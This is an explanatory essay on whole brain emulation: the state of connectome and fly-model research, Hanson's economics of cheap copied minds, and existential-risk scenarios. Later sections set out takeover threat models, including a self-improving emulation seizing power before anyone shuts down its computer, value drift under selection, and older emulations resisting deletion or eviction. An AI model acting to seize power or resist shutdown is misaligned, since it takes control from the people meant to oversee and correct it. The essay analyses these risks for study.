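# Whole brain emulation and existential risk

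## What whole brain emulation is and what would count as an existential catastrophe

Whole brain emulation is a proposal to copy a particular brain into software that would think and act as the brain's owner did. Researchers would scan the brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections, work out the rules by which those parts behave, and run the result on a computer. The running copy is an emulation, and many people call the process mind uploading. Nobody has yet done it for any animal, even a worm with some 300 neurons, and a human brain has about 86 billion.

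An existential catastrophe is an event that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Some writers think whole brain emulation could cause one, because software minds could be very numerous, very fast and hard to govern. Others hope that copies of known and trusted people would be safer than AI built from scratch. The research itself is also a concern, because knowledge of how brains work could help AI developers long before anyone can copy a person.

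### From a brain to a running program

To map a brain's wiring, technicians chemically fix the dead tissue to preserve its structure, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces every neuron through the stack, and people then correct the tracing. Correction has been the most laborious part. Schons's 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer* gives 20 to 30 minutes for an image of a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, though a recent tracing tool from Google cuts the human share of the work by a factor of about 80. The result is a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them.

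A connectome shows which cells connect to which, but much less about the strength or chemistry of those connections. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) point out in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a technical survey of the field, that electron microscopes capture little of the molecular detail (receptors, ion channels, neurotransmitters) that the strength of a connection depends on. Expansion microscopy preserves more of this detail. Researchers swell the tissue in a polymer until an ordinary light microscope can resolve single synapses, the junctions between neurons, and they can then stain particular proteins.

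Researchers have to watch living brains to learn how the parts function. They implant electrodes, engineer neurons to glow when active, or use light to switch chosen neurons on and off and see what follows. No one has recorded even 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once, cell by cell, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect coverage in mammals to stay limited for the foreseeable future. An emulation of a person would therefore depend on inferring what each neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

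Modellers then write an equation for each neuron. A simple version is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, in which a voltage rises with each incoming signal, drains away between signals, and triggers a spike when it crosses a threshold. More detailed versions model the individual ion channels in the cell's membrane. Schons estimates that even a simple model neuron has between 100 and 10,000 adjustable numbers, all of which modellers must set so that the model's activity resembles the recordings. He thinks the shortage of data for this fitting, more than any shortage of computing power, is the main reason good models of even small animals do not exist.

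An emulation also needs update rules, which describe how neurons and synapses change with experience and which learning and lasting memory depend on. A connectome records the wiring at a single moment, but living synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish as an animal learns. A model that had a woman's wiring exactly right but held every synapse fixed might answer a question as she would, yet form no lasting memory of having answered, so it could pass for her only briefly. In arguments about risk, whole brain emulation therefore means software that behaves as the brain's owner would over long periods.

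Finally, the model needs a simulated or robotic body and a world to act in. Engineers must convert light, sound and perhaps hormone levels into neural input, and neural output into speech or movement. A body also lets researchers test the model by comparing its behavior with the animal's, in addition to comparing their neural activity.

### Emulation, simulation and the particular person

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing their internal causes, and an emulation if it matches the outputs by reproducing those causes "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that she never wrote down, it will most likely invent one, because a diary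 contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a 2026 newsletter article from Preserving Hope, contrasts emulation with simulation using examples from computing. A laptop that emulates an old games console reproduces the logic of the console's hardware, so the game runs as it did on the console, even in parts that nobody tested. A weather simulation, by contrast, is useful for a week and then drifts away from the actual weather.

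The distinction matters for safety because anyone who expects a copy of a conscientious person to be conscientious is assuming that the copy contains whatever in her brain made her so. An emulation would also live in circumstances that no human has met, such as running beside a thousand copies of itself, and a model that only imitated her past behaviour would be least reliable there. But the copy will contain what made her conscientious only if the modellers chose a fine enough level of detail, and nobody knows which level that is. Modelling neurons and synapses may be enough, or it may be necessary to include glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones, or the states of single molecules. A model built one level too coarse would be a simulation that its makers had mistaken for an emulation, and short tests might not reveal the error.

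People use "emulation" more loosely than these definitions suggest. On the website for their survey, Zanichelli and colleagues say a "minimal brain emulation" must have nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, several cell types, and activity on the timescale of neural spikes. The list omits the update rules, so a model that learns nothing could qualify. Schons, who led that project, includes them in his own list of essentials. He has written that large language models are not brain simulators, but he told the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, that in a sense they are.

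The phrase "digital brain" is used even more broadly. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a planned predictive model of the human brain, for which researchers scan volunteers while they watch and describe audiovisual scenes. Such a model could be valuable to medicine, but it is neither an emulation nor a step in copying anyone, because non-invasive scanning cannot resolve individual neurons.

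Emulating a human brain is also different from emulating a particular person. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because modellers will have to pool data from many individuals to get everything they need. Such an emulation might think like a human without having any real person's memories. Arguments about how easily emulations can be copied would still apply to it, as long as it could do work. But much of the case that emulation would be safe depends on choosing trustworthy people to copy, and that reasoning would not apply.

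### What exists for worms, flies and mice

The roundworm *C. elegans* has had a published connectome since 1986. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has built a model on it that can crawl, and a newer model, BAAIWorm, adds simple sensing and a realistic zigzag path. Real worms also learn to approach smells they associate with food, but the OpenWorm model does not yet learn. Part of the difficulty is that the connectome omits so much. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of them. Signals often departed from the routes the anatomy predicted, because neurons also influence each other chemically outside their synapses.

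Fruit flies have supplied the best results so far. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a complete connectome of the adult fly brain in *Nature*, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synaptic connections. The same issue included a model of the whole brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues had built from simple integrate-and-fire neurons. When they fed it a sugar signal, activity spread through the network in a pattern reasonably close to recordings from real flies and reached the neurons that drive feeding. Many people were surprised that a wiring diagram alone could predict this much, and the result is evidence for the approach. The evidence is about circuits, though. As Schons notes, most of the virtual brain was silent during the test, and the model does not fly, socialise or learn. In June 2026 a team led from Harvard and Princeton added the fly's nerve cord, its version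 of a spinal cord, to the map. The combined connectome, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*, suggests that local circuits near the limbs control many actions without direction from a single centre in the brain.

No connectome exists for the mouse, whose brain has about 70 million neurons. The largest piece mapped in such detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. Princeton University (2025) announced that map after nine years of work, and people are still correcting the tracing. Modellers have built a model of a column of that cortex, with 230,000 neurons by the Allen Institute's count and 50,000 by Schons's. A separate team has simulated the mouse cortex using software from the Allen Institute, and a member of the team called the result "only the first step".

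Simulating as many neurons as a human brain has is easier than simulating a brain accurately. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated about five minutes of activity in a model with that many neurons, using 14,000 graphics processors and running at 1/120th of natural speed. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of the real number of synapses. The run shows that a supercomputer can hold a network of that size, but it gives almost no information about whether the network resembles a person.

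A claim circulated in March 2026 that a startup, Eon Systems, had "uploaded a fruit fly". The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* was typical of the coverage. A video showed a virtual fly walking to food, stopping to groom and then eating, beside a flickering picture of its brain. Eon's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team joined Shiu's brain model to an existing simulated body. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activated sensory neurons, the brain model ran, and the program read the activity of a few hand-picked output neurons as commands such as "forward" or "turn". Ready-made controllers, already trained to imitate a fly's gait, moved the legs. Eon concedes that the model's visual activity hardly affects behaviour and that learning is "largely missing".

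Preserving Hope replies that one could replace the brain model with three or four simple rules (if dusty, groom; if there is sugar, eat; otherwise walk) and produce much the same video. *The digital sphinx*, a paper on whether a worm brain can control a fly body, tests that objection experimentally. According to a reviewer, its model uses deliberately absurd biological assumptions and still moves convincingly after training. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, has answered that uploading comes in levels. Perhaps it does, but then Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, and the 2026 demonstration did not bring the fly to a higher level. Eon showed that a connectome model and a body can exchange signals in a closed loop, which is useful engineering.

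A second wave followed in September, when hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games after the release of a connectome for the male fly's nervous system. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) reviewed the demonstrations whose code he could find. Most lacked a full loop from sensation to movement, and the Beat Saber fly had been trained on one song and could not play others. Nobody appears to have claimed a finished mouse emulation. The Allen Institute's May 2026 article estimates that full fly and zebrafish emulations are three to eight years away and a human one a few decades away. Those figures come from a survey whose five authors include Shiu, who worked on Eon's fly and holds shares in the company.

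### Existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition in *Existential Risks* (2002). An existential risk is one where a bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Even a war that killed most people would fall outside this definition if the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom's list of such risks included an upload that enhances itself and seizes power.

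Writers on emulation often conflate three different outcomes. Biological humans might die out while emulations survive. All intelligence that began on Earth, including emulations, might end. Or intelligent life might survive but permanently lose most of its possible future, for instance under rulers nobody could ever remove.

By definition, it is an existential catastrophe if all Earth-originating intelligent life dies out, or if it survives but loses most of its potential. The extinction of biological humans is harder to classify because "Earth-originating intelligent life" includes software minds, so the answer depends on whether those minds are conscious and whether their future is worth having. Many arguments about emulation strongly support one bad outcome but only weakly support more severe ones. For example, showing that cheap copies would drive human wages below the cost of living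 would establish that humans would face poverty. Concluding that they would go extinct requires further premises about property, politics and welfare, and concluding that everything Earth's intelligence might have achieved would be lost requires still more.

### What follows from being software

These arguments depend mostly on four properties of emulations, none of which requires an emulation to be more intelligent than the person it came from.

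An emulation can be copied because its whole state (wiring, synaptic strengths, current activity) is data. Duplicating a worker with twenty years of training would require only the hardware and the time to transfer the file, whereas a second human worker has to grow up and be educated.

An emulation's speed depends on the computer running it. A faster computer would let it do more thinking per hour, though moving data between processors currently limits speed more than arithmetic does. The Fudan model's 120-fold slowdown was due to its computer. Copying multiplies the effect of speed, so a thousand copies running at ten times human speed would do ten thousand years of one person's thinking in a calendar year.

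An emulation can be saved and restored for the same reason it can be copied. Whoever controls the computer can store the emulation's state, stop it, and later restart it from the same moment, with no memory of what happened after the save. An emulation need not age or die as long as somebody keeps the file. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats this as a reason to fear that one generation's values could stay in power for a very long time.

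An emulation can be edited because every synapse in the model is represented by a number that someone can change. Researchers might copy a brain faithfully while understanding very little of it, so early edits could be as crude as brain surgery. An employer or a government could still shape minds it did not understand by making a thousand copies of an emulation, altering each one at random, keeping the one that suited its purposes and deleting the rest.

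### Dangerous minds or dangerous research

Trying to build emulations could be dangerous even if the finished emulations would be as safe as the people they came from. The work requires scanning, recording and modelling brains, which could yield partial brain emulation, meaning models or methods that capture some of what makes brains capable without reproducing a person. AI developers could use that knowledge to build neuromorphic AI, which uses principles taken from the brain but doesn't copy any particular brain. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that neuromorphic AI would be less safe than other kinds. The Allen Institute lists more accurate and efficient AI among the benefits that brain emulation may bring, so some researchers see the spillover that worries Bostrom as a reason to do the work.

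Conversely, the research might add little to AI, which has advanced so far without a connectome, but lead to emulations that somebody misuses. 80,000 Hours raises the concern that if emulations came before other advanced AI and did not prevent it, humanity would have to get through two dangerous transitions when it might have faced only one. A person deciding whether to fund brain scanning is choosing among different probabilities of finished emulations, half-finished ones and brain-inspired AI, and of the order in which they arrive, rather than between a world with emulations and a world without them.

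The debate about consequences dates from 1994, when the economist Robin Hanson worked out in *If Uploads Come First* what cheap copying would do to population and wages. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published a technical roadmap in 2008, and Bostrom's 2014 book connected emulation to the problem of making advanced AI safe. Since then, work on the engineering has mostly been separate from work on the risks. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately leave ethical and social questions out of their survey, and Schons says in his 2026 essay that the risks fall outside his investigations. He writes that he took up the subject hoping emulation would help contain the harms of advanced AI, but that he is now less certain it would, given how fast AI has moved.

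## How competition among copied minds could displace humans and erode human values

Emulations could ruin most people without being hostile to anyone. Robin Hanson argues that the trouble starts when an employer can copy a trained worker for little more than the price of a computer.

### Why wages would fall to the cost of hardware

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines a contract lawyer who has become an emulation. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start with her training but none of her possessions. She is indifferent to having company, so she agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether it could earn enough to cover its costs. The copy could even borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. As long as lawyers earn more than a copy's costs, she and her copies have reason to accept further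 offers. Each new copy adds to the supply of legal work and lowers the price. Copying stops when the wage reaches the lowest level that any capable emulation will accept for a copy of itself.

Hanson argued that wages would fall even if most emulations refused to be copied, as long as enough were willing that they could not conspire to keep their pay up. The number of contract lawyers, for example, would rise while many of the original lawyers lost their jobs, and a large share of the profession could be copies of one woman. Retraining would not help for long, because copies would learn any trade that paid more than the cost of running and training them. Hanson expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers, since early emulations would lack good bodies.

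He later told Gizmodo that the wage in each type of job would equal the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training one emulation divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the work.

In a hypothetical example, a human lawyer earns $100,000 a year and needs $20,000 for food and housing. Running an emulated lawyer at human speed costs $5,000 a year. Training the first one cost $1 million, or $100 per copy across 10,000 copies, and competitors require another $900 per copy to enter the market, for a total of $6,000. At a wage of $100,000, each copy brings in $94,000 more than that, so there is an incentive to make more copies. At $50,000, the surplus is still $44,000. The incentive disappears only when the wage falls to $6,000, less than a third of what the human needs to stay alive. Running emulations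 faster makes little difference. If one runs ten times as fast on hardware that costs ten times as much, it drafts ten times as many contracts at the same cost per contract.

A person with enough capital can live without wages. For example, $400,000 invested at 5 per cent yields $20,000 a year. Emulations need computers, electricity and buildings, so most of each $6,000 wage goes to whoever owns those things. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, a book-length forecast of an economy run by emulations ("ems"), expects output to double every few weeks. If $10,000 in savings kept pace with an economy that doubled every month, it would grow to $320,000 in five months. Bryan Caplan, another economist, argues in a critique for Econlib (2016) that zoning rules and shortages of key resources would prevent such growth, and says he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's annual growth rate.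 At ordinary returns, $10,000 yields about $500 a year, and people without savings receive no investment income at any growth rate.

How far wages fall also matters. Hanson estimates that almost all wages would fall to within roughly a factor of four of hardware costs once 1,000 scanned humans were competing for jobs and engineers had found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. At the top of that range, the human lawyer in the example would earn $20,000 and barely get by. A reviewer on Bayesian Investor asks whether "near subsistence" means 1 per cent or 50 per cent above the minimum, and thinks Hanson hints at 50 per cent. Emulations could undercut humans only if their hardware were cheap, which rules out any that needed a supercomputer, as the Fudan simulation did.

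Hanson also assumes that nothing else can do the work. In *The Age of Em* he expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived, which seemed more plausible in 2016 than it does now. If ordinary software could draft the contracts for $500, nobody would pay an emulation $6,000 to do it, and humans would still lose their wages, but to software rather than emulations.

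### From lost wages to extinction

Many people already live without wages. For the loss of wages to lead to extinction, humans everywhere would also have to lose their property, the political protection that could get them an income without it, or both. People with property could buy food, and a government could support the rest by taxing emulations for as long as it was willing to do so.

Hanson's case for optimism is that humans would begin by owning everything from which the new economy grew. In 1994 he argued that most people would get richer if they held a broad mix of assets, including shares in firms that lent to emulations. If they had failed to diversify, governments could tax copies and compensate the losers, though he admitted that political systems often miss such bargains. His claim is also about humans "as a group", and the group could stay rich while billions of people who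 owned almost nothing went hungry, which would be horrific but not extinction.

Emulations might seize human property. In a passage of *The Age of Em* reproduced by Econlib, Hanson responds that humans could occupy a position like that of retirees today. Workers don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial system everyone relies on, and partly because they have retired friends and relatives. He made the same point in 1994, arguing that short people don't kill all the tall people because they would have to wonder who was next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he advised letting emulations live, work, borrow and lend alongside humans, and warned against treating them as property. In a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he compares choosing future robots to choosing a country to retire in. He argues that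 a retiree should care more about whether the locals obey a law that protects her than about whether they share her values.

The comparison with pensioners is weak because workers expect to grow old, whereas emulations would not expect to become biological humans. Hanson concedes this, but replies that emulations would have their own retirees with similar vulnerabilities. Lawmakers could still protect retired emulations and exclude humans, much as present laws distinguish citizens from foreigners. Humans would also struggle to defend themselves in a legal system that ran at the speed of emulations. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed, which Hanson considers typical, would live through nearly three years in one day.

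Caplan calculates that, because emulations would experience millennia in one human year, even a 0.5 per cent chance that each generation would expropriate humanity implies a chance of around 40 per cent per human year. His figure requires about 100 generations. At Hanson's typical speed, a year would contain 40 generations of 25 years each, and the risk would be about 18 per cent, which is still very high. The calculation also assumes that every generation carries the same, independent risk. The risk might fall over time if early generations built courts and banks that depended on human property, or rise if emulations gradually stopped needing human customers or investors. The 0.5 per cent is an illustration, and nobody has a way to estimate the real number.

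In an exchange on Econlib (2016), Hanson replied that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry". He expects the era of emulations to last only a year or two of calendar time, and said he could say little about what would follow, even if humans survived it. This is a large concession about existential risk, because a catastrophe after that era would be as permanent as one during it.

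Caplan himself does not expect a revolt. He argues that humans would decide which brains to copy and would choose docile ones. In a later post for Econlib (2016), he predicts that a large majority of emulations would in effect be slaves. Docile workers might well leave human property alone, but they would be obeying their owners, so their docility would not protect anyone the owners wanted to rob.

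A recent debate about AI systems that are not copied from people bears on Hanson's advice. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that present law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They propose letting AIs make contracts and hold property. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive explains that an AI with assets would put them at risk by rebelling, though he accepts that some goals would lead to rebellion regardless. The same reasoning should apply to emulations, and it supports integrating them. But owning property would give emulations a stake in property as an institution, which they could preserve for themselves while denying property rights to humans.

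### Selection against whatever does not pay

Competition would also affect the emulations' own values. Hanson argued in 1994 that as wages fell, the population would soon come mostly from the few originals most willing to work for very little. Investors would speed this up by lending to capable people with pliable values, who would be the most likely to repay. Selection would favor lineages that got the best long-term return from each copy, each new skill and each hour of leisure, while lineages that copied themselves wildly would run out of money. Hanson expected rest that made workers more productive to survive and other "frills" to disappear. Emulations reluctant to die would also be at a disadvantage, because those that regarded the end of a short-lived copy as no worse than forgetting a party would take jobs that others refused.

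The emulations in *The Age of Em* are recognisably human. They work perhaps twelve hours a day, but they also marry, practise religion and relax in beautiful virtual surroundings. They remain human-like because Hanson assumes that brains are still too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise them beyond limited tweaks. He wrote in 1994 that once people could redesign minds substantially, the era would be over and the future much harder to project.

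Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) considers what competition might do when minds can change that much. An emulation might stop doing its own arithmetic and rent a specialised module for it, as a firm outsources its payroll, and later outsource its writing and planning too. If a bundle of modules could do a person's work for less money, modules would gradually replace people in the economy, and the modules might not be conscious. Minds that stayed whole could also lose much of what makes life good. Humour, music, play and love presumably helped our ancestors to survive or find mates, but nonstop drudgery might be more competitive in a different economy. Bostrom's worst case is a society more intricate and productive than ours, with nobody left whose life could go well or badly. That would be an existential catastrophe even if there had been no violence and the economy had kept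 growing.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explains why cautious emulations might go along with this. Suppose a software change raises productivity but risks causing insanity or changing values. A group that adopts it successfully can expand enormously, while a group that declines may no longer earn enough to pay for its hardware. Everyone then has a reason to take the risk, even though they would all prefer to avoid it.

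Much depends on whether the things we value are really a waste to an employer. Hanson, replying to a reader in the comments on Caplan's critique, pointed out that nobody knows of a "self-awareness" part of the brain that one could remove and leave the rest working. If consciousness is part of how brains think flexibly, competition would preserve it. The reader answered that anyone able to emulate a brain would surely know how to alter it in almost any way. That does not follow, but people might learn how by experimenting on millions of copies. Play may also help creative workers. Bostrom allows that extravagant display could survive as a way to advertise one's quality, though it could serve that purpose without anybody enjoying it.

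A lineage can also lose a competition without dying out. Suppose two lineages start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and doubles each month, while the other spends a tenth of its gains on play and grows by 90 per cent. After two years, the playful lineage would hold a little under a quarter of their combined wealth, down from half, but it would be millions of times richer than when it started. It could keep playing as long as it owned its hardware and nobody took it away. An emulation that rented its hardware out of its wages would face the same problem as the human lawyer. Shulman's prediction that more productive lineages would make existence unaffordable for others applies to those "dependent on wages". Secure property would therefore protect some human values as well as some humans.

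### Burning the cosmic commons

Property would be hardest to secure in space. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models colonists who spread from star to star by launching probes. Hanson wrote it to help explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, but it describes the same competitive pressure. He assumes that whoever reaches an empty star system first gets it, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim against rivals travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also assumes that colonists want different things, act independently and keep expanding for a very long time.

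The number of new colonies that each colony founds is then roughly

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources the colony has gathered, less the fixed cost of a launch site, C is the cost of each probe, and A is the number of probes it must launch for one to survive the journey. Suppose G is 2 at the frontier. Some colonists could launch sooner, with fewer resources, and still replace themselves, and they would pull ahead of everybody else. Their descendants would then hold the frontier until someone went faster again. The process ends when G equals 1 and there is nothing left to trade for speed. If one probe in a million survives, each colony launches a million of them to found a single successor, and spends nothing on making anyone's life worth living.

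In a mailing list discussion with Hanson (1998), the cryptographer Wei Dai objected. He suggested that competitive pressure would apply only at the borders of a colonised region, so the interior might stay relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interior would stay that way for very long, but said that someone would have to work out a model to see.

Shulman used the argument in 2010 as an example of existential risk, but in 2012 he gave a strong reply to it on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium. He imagines "Locusts", who care only about expanding, racing against "Eudaimonians", who want to fill the universe with happy lives. The Eudaimonians can travel almost as fast if they wait to create those lives until they have reached the most distant galaxies. Their probes must carry extra instructions, but these are tiny compared with the navigational and industrial data that any probe needs.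 Error-correcting codes could keep the instructions intact on the way. By his figures, the Eudaimonians would be about a hundredth of a light year behind after the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years. The expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can go, so the gap would never grow large enough to matter.

A commenter who appears to be Hanson agreed that this could work if patient colonists controlled a large part of the initial frontier, but thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding a human who has it. Another reader objected that colonists might have to spend their resources defending the systems they had settled, which seems the more serious difficulty. Shulman thought the distances would make attack difficult, and that settlers under threat could at least use their resources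 quickly. If he is right, cosmic waste is much less inevitable than the 1998 model suggests, although somebody who cares about welfare still has to launch many probes early.

### A strange future or a catastrophe

Hanson thinks that most emulations would find it good to be an emulation. He says they would be poor, with wages that barely covered their costs, but they need not feel hunger, sickness or physical exhaustion, and they would be no stranger to us than we would be to our ancestors. He adds that subsistence wages have been normal for most of history. Caplan replies that no parent would be comforted to hear this about their child's future. He also suspects that employers would use pain to motivate emulations, since they could not quit, and cites the scientists who built Stalin's bomb in fear of execution. Hanson answers that threats of pain do not drive the most productive people today.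 One Soviet project is weak evidence about a whole economy, but Hanson's examples are mostly of people who are free to leave, unlike the emulations Caplan describes.

Caplan nevertheless describes Hanson's scenario, taken at face value, as very bright for biological humans, who would be fabulously rich, though he complains that Hanson writes almost nothing about their lives in the book (Econlib, 2016). Shulman and Bostrom worry about a later population that earlier humans and emulations would both consider worthless. Hanson's hopeful picture does not contradict this, because it covers a year or two in which minds have hardly changed. Fitch notes in an interview with Hanson (*So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*) that Hanson puts the odds of the book being completely accurate at less than one in a thousand.

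### Whether global coordination is the only remedy

A worldwide limit on copying could stop wages from collapsing, but Hanson thinks it would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. Shulman argues that national limits would be fragile because, if economies can double in weeks, one country that allowed unrestricted copying could soon have most of the world's economic and military power, and others might drop their limits to keep up. He and Bostrom therefore see a singleton, a single authority that nobody can challenge, as a way to control the competition.

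Hanson disagrees, arguing in *Shulman On Superorgs* on Overcoming Bias that property rights, contracts and trade could supply most of the coordination that emulations need. A copy could agree to the terms of its life before it existed, including that it would end when it could no longer pay for itself. These arrangements would keep order among emulations, but they would not raise wages or stop selection for cheap workers, and Hanson does not claim they would.

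Countries could prevent some of these harms without a world authority. A country could give every citizen a share in a fund that owned foreign assets, so that its citizens would gain from emulation economies even if it banned copying. Reliable courts could let people and playful lineages keep what they owned while others outgrew them. Preventing every dangerous alteration to minds is much harder, because a single country that allowed one could force the rest to either allow it too or fall behind. Agreements about space colonization have the tightest deadline. Hanson (2008) writes that how our descendants treat the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era, and Shulman expects dispersal among the stars to make a singleton infeasible, so any binding agreement about what colonists may do would have to be made before they leave.

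## How groups of copies could take power and keep it

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that a singleton can defeat any challenge to its rule and control the major features of the world it governs. It could be a democratic world government or a tyrant. Governments might create a singleton by treaty, but an emulation, or a large group of its copies, might also become one by force.

### One emulation that improves itself

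In the simplest scenario, a single emulation takes over. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom supposes that emulation arrives before human-level AI. Someone makes an emulation smarter by running it faster, giving it more computing power or streamlining its design. The emulation then makes itself smarter still, and each version is better than the last at designing the next. If this happens suddenly, one emulation could far surpass every human while everyone else stays roughly as they are. It could invent new weapons or machines, prevent other people from uploading, and arrange the future to suit itself. Bostrom counts this as an existential catastrophe because such a world might realise only a tiny part of what is possible and desirable, even if the emulation enjoyed it.

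For this to happen, the emulation must be ahead of every other AI, since one that started at human level would have no advantage if more capable systems already existed. It must want power for itself, and want a future that others would find bad or badly limited. It must turn its intelligence into control before anyone shuts down the computer it runs on. And its ability to find improvements must grow faster than the difficulty of finding them.

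A simple calculation shows how much depends on that difficulty. Suppose an emulation that does its own engineering takes 12 months to double its speed, and each further doubling takes r times as much work as the one before. Since it works twice as fast after every doubling, the nth doubling takes

12 × (r/2)ⁿ⁻¹ months

If r is 1.5, the doublings take 12 months, then 9, then a little under 7, and the emulation reaches whatever speed its hardware allows within four years. If r is 3, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress soon becomes very slow. Nobody knows what r would be for an emulation.

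Hanson, whom Shulman quotes in his 2008 post *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, expected several orders of magnitude of efficiency gains to come easily, after which further gains would quickly get hard to find. That limit would prevent an endless runaway but might still allow a takeover. Three orders of magnitude would let emulations that started at human speed run a thousand times faster. A project that reached that speed one month before its rivals would get more than eighty years of thinking from each emulation before the rivals caught up.

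Shulman's post also suggests that taking power would not require a lone genius. A billion-dollar project might employ thousands of engineers, who would become more expert as they worked, and it could copy them once its emulations were fast enough to be useful. The danger would then come from a company or government with a very fast workforce.

### Improvement by trial and selection

Streamlining a brain's design requires some knowledge of how it works, and the first people to run emulations may have very little. They could still edit copies at random, keep the ones best at solving difficult problems, and repeat this over many generations. Natural selection produced human intelligence in a similar way, and a computer could get through the generations much faster.

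The tests would measure ability, so they could miss an alteration's other effects. For example, an alteration might help an emulation concentrate by dulling its sympathy for other people, and the researchers would record a success. Suppose each alteration that passes the tests has a 2 per cent chance of also changing something important about what the emulation wants. After 100 generations, the chance of at least one such change is about 87 per cent. This value drift, a gradual change in what a mind or population wants, could produce an emulation with superhuman abilities and aims that the original person would have hated.

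The method works only if some random alterations help. Most changes to an adult brain would resemble injuries, so researchers might need enough hardware to test millions of copies before they found an improved one. They would also need tests that measured general intelligence and not just skill at the tests themselves. And they would have to be willing to create and delete enormous numbers of damaged minds, so the people (or emulations) most likely to try the method would be those with the fewest scruples. Early scanning would probably destroy the brain, so the first volunteers might also be unusually fond of risk, although researchers could avoid relying on such volunteers by scanning the preserved brains of people who had died.

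Because emulations start with human values, drift that only partly corrupted those values might lead to a future much worse than it could have been but much better than extinction. Researchers could also stop once the emulations were somewhat smarter than humans, or pause between generations so that the improved emulations could look for a safer way to continue. Emulated supervisors running at the same speed as the candidates would help because they would have more time to notice problems. If each test took a week of the candidates' own time, 100 generations at a thousand times human speed would take about 17 hours for a human supervisor but nearly two years for an emulated one. However, everyone able to run such an experiment would have to be careful, which probably requires either strict regulation or a monopoly on the technology, and a monopoly would also concentrate power.

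### Why it pays to accept deletion

An emulation with billions of reliable helpers could be dangerous without being much smarter than a human. Shulman's 2010 paper describes how it might get them from what he calls a superorganism, a group of related emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He argues that such groups would spread because they would produce much more than emulations that cared about their own survival.

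One advantage of emulations is that they could be copied when they are working at their best. Human productivity varies a great deal with tiredness, distraction and boredom, and people have to stop working to sleep. An emulation's owners could save its state regularly, identify the most productive saved state, and start a fresh copy from it for every short task. When the copy finished, they would delete it and use the computer for the next one.

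Suppose a translator works 8 hours in every 24 and averages half her best speed. She produces a sixth of what she would if she always worked at her best, so restoring her peak state for each task would get six times as much work from the same hardware. Shulman says only that the gain might be severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. For longer jobs, a copy could first study the material, and its owners could then save its new state and make short-lived copies from it for each part of the work. If every copy lasted an hour, a single computer would run and delete 24 copies a day.

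Shulman thinks the gains from training could be larger, because they would accumulate. A superorganism could teach the same subject to thousands or millions of copies in different ways, use the copies that learned best as templates for the next round, and delete the others. It could also try software changes that mimic drugs, surgery or genetic differences. Most of these would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive. Some discoveries would work only on that brain, so competitors could not use them.

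A superorganism could also protect its discoveries without patents. An improved emulation that copied itself without limit would drive down its own wages and never recover what the research had cost. Members of a superorganism would all want the group to profit, so they could limit their numbers.

Emulations that cared about their own survival would object to all of this. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, describes turning off a copy after use as, in a sense, killing a person. Shulman had raised the danger of resistance in another 2008 post. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] "Evicting" brain emulations* summarises his argument that slightly better models would keep displacing older ones, which would be unhappy about losing their computers. If the older ones were smarter, faster and more united than humans, they could be very dangerous. An employer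 could avoid such resistance by using emulations that accepted deletion, but those emulations might be even more united.

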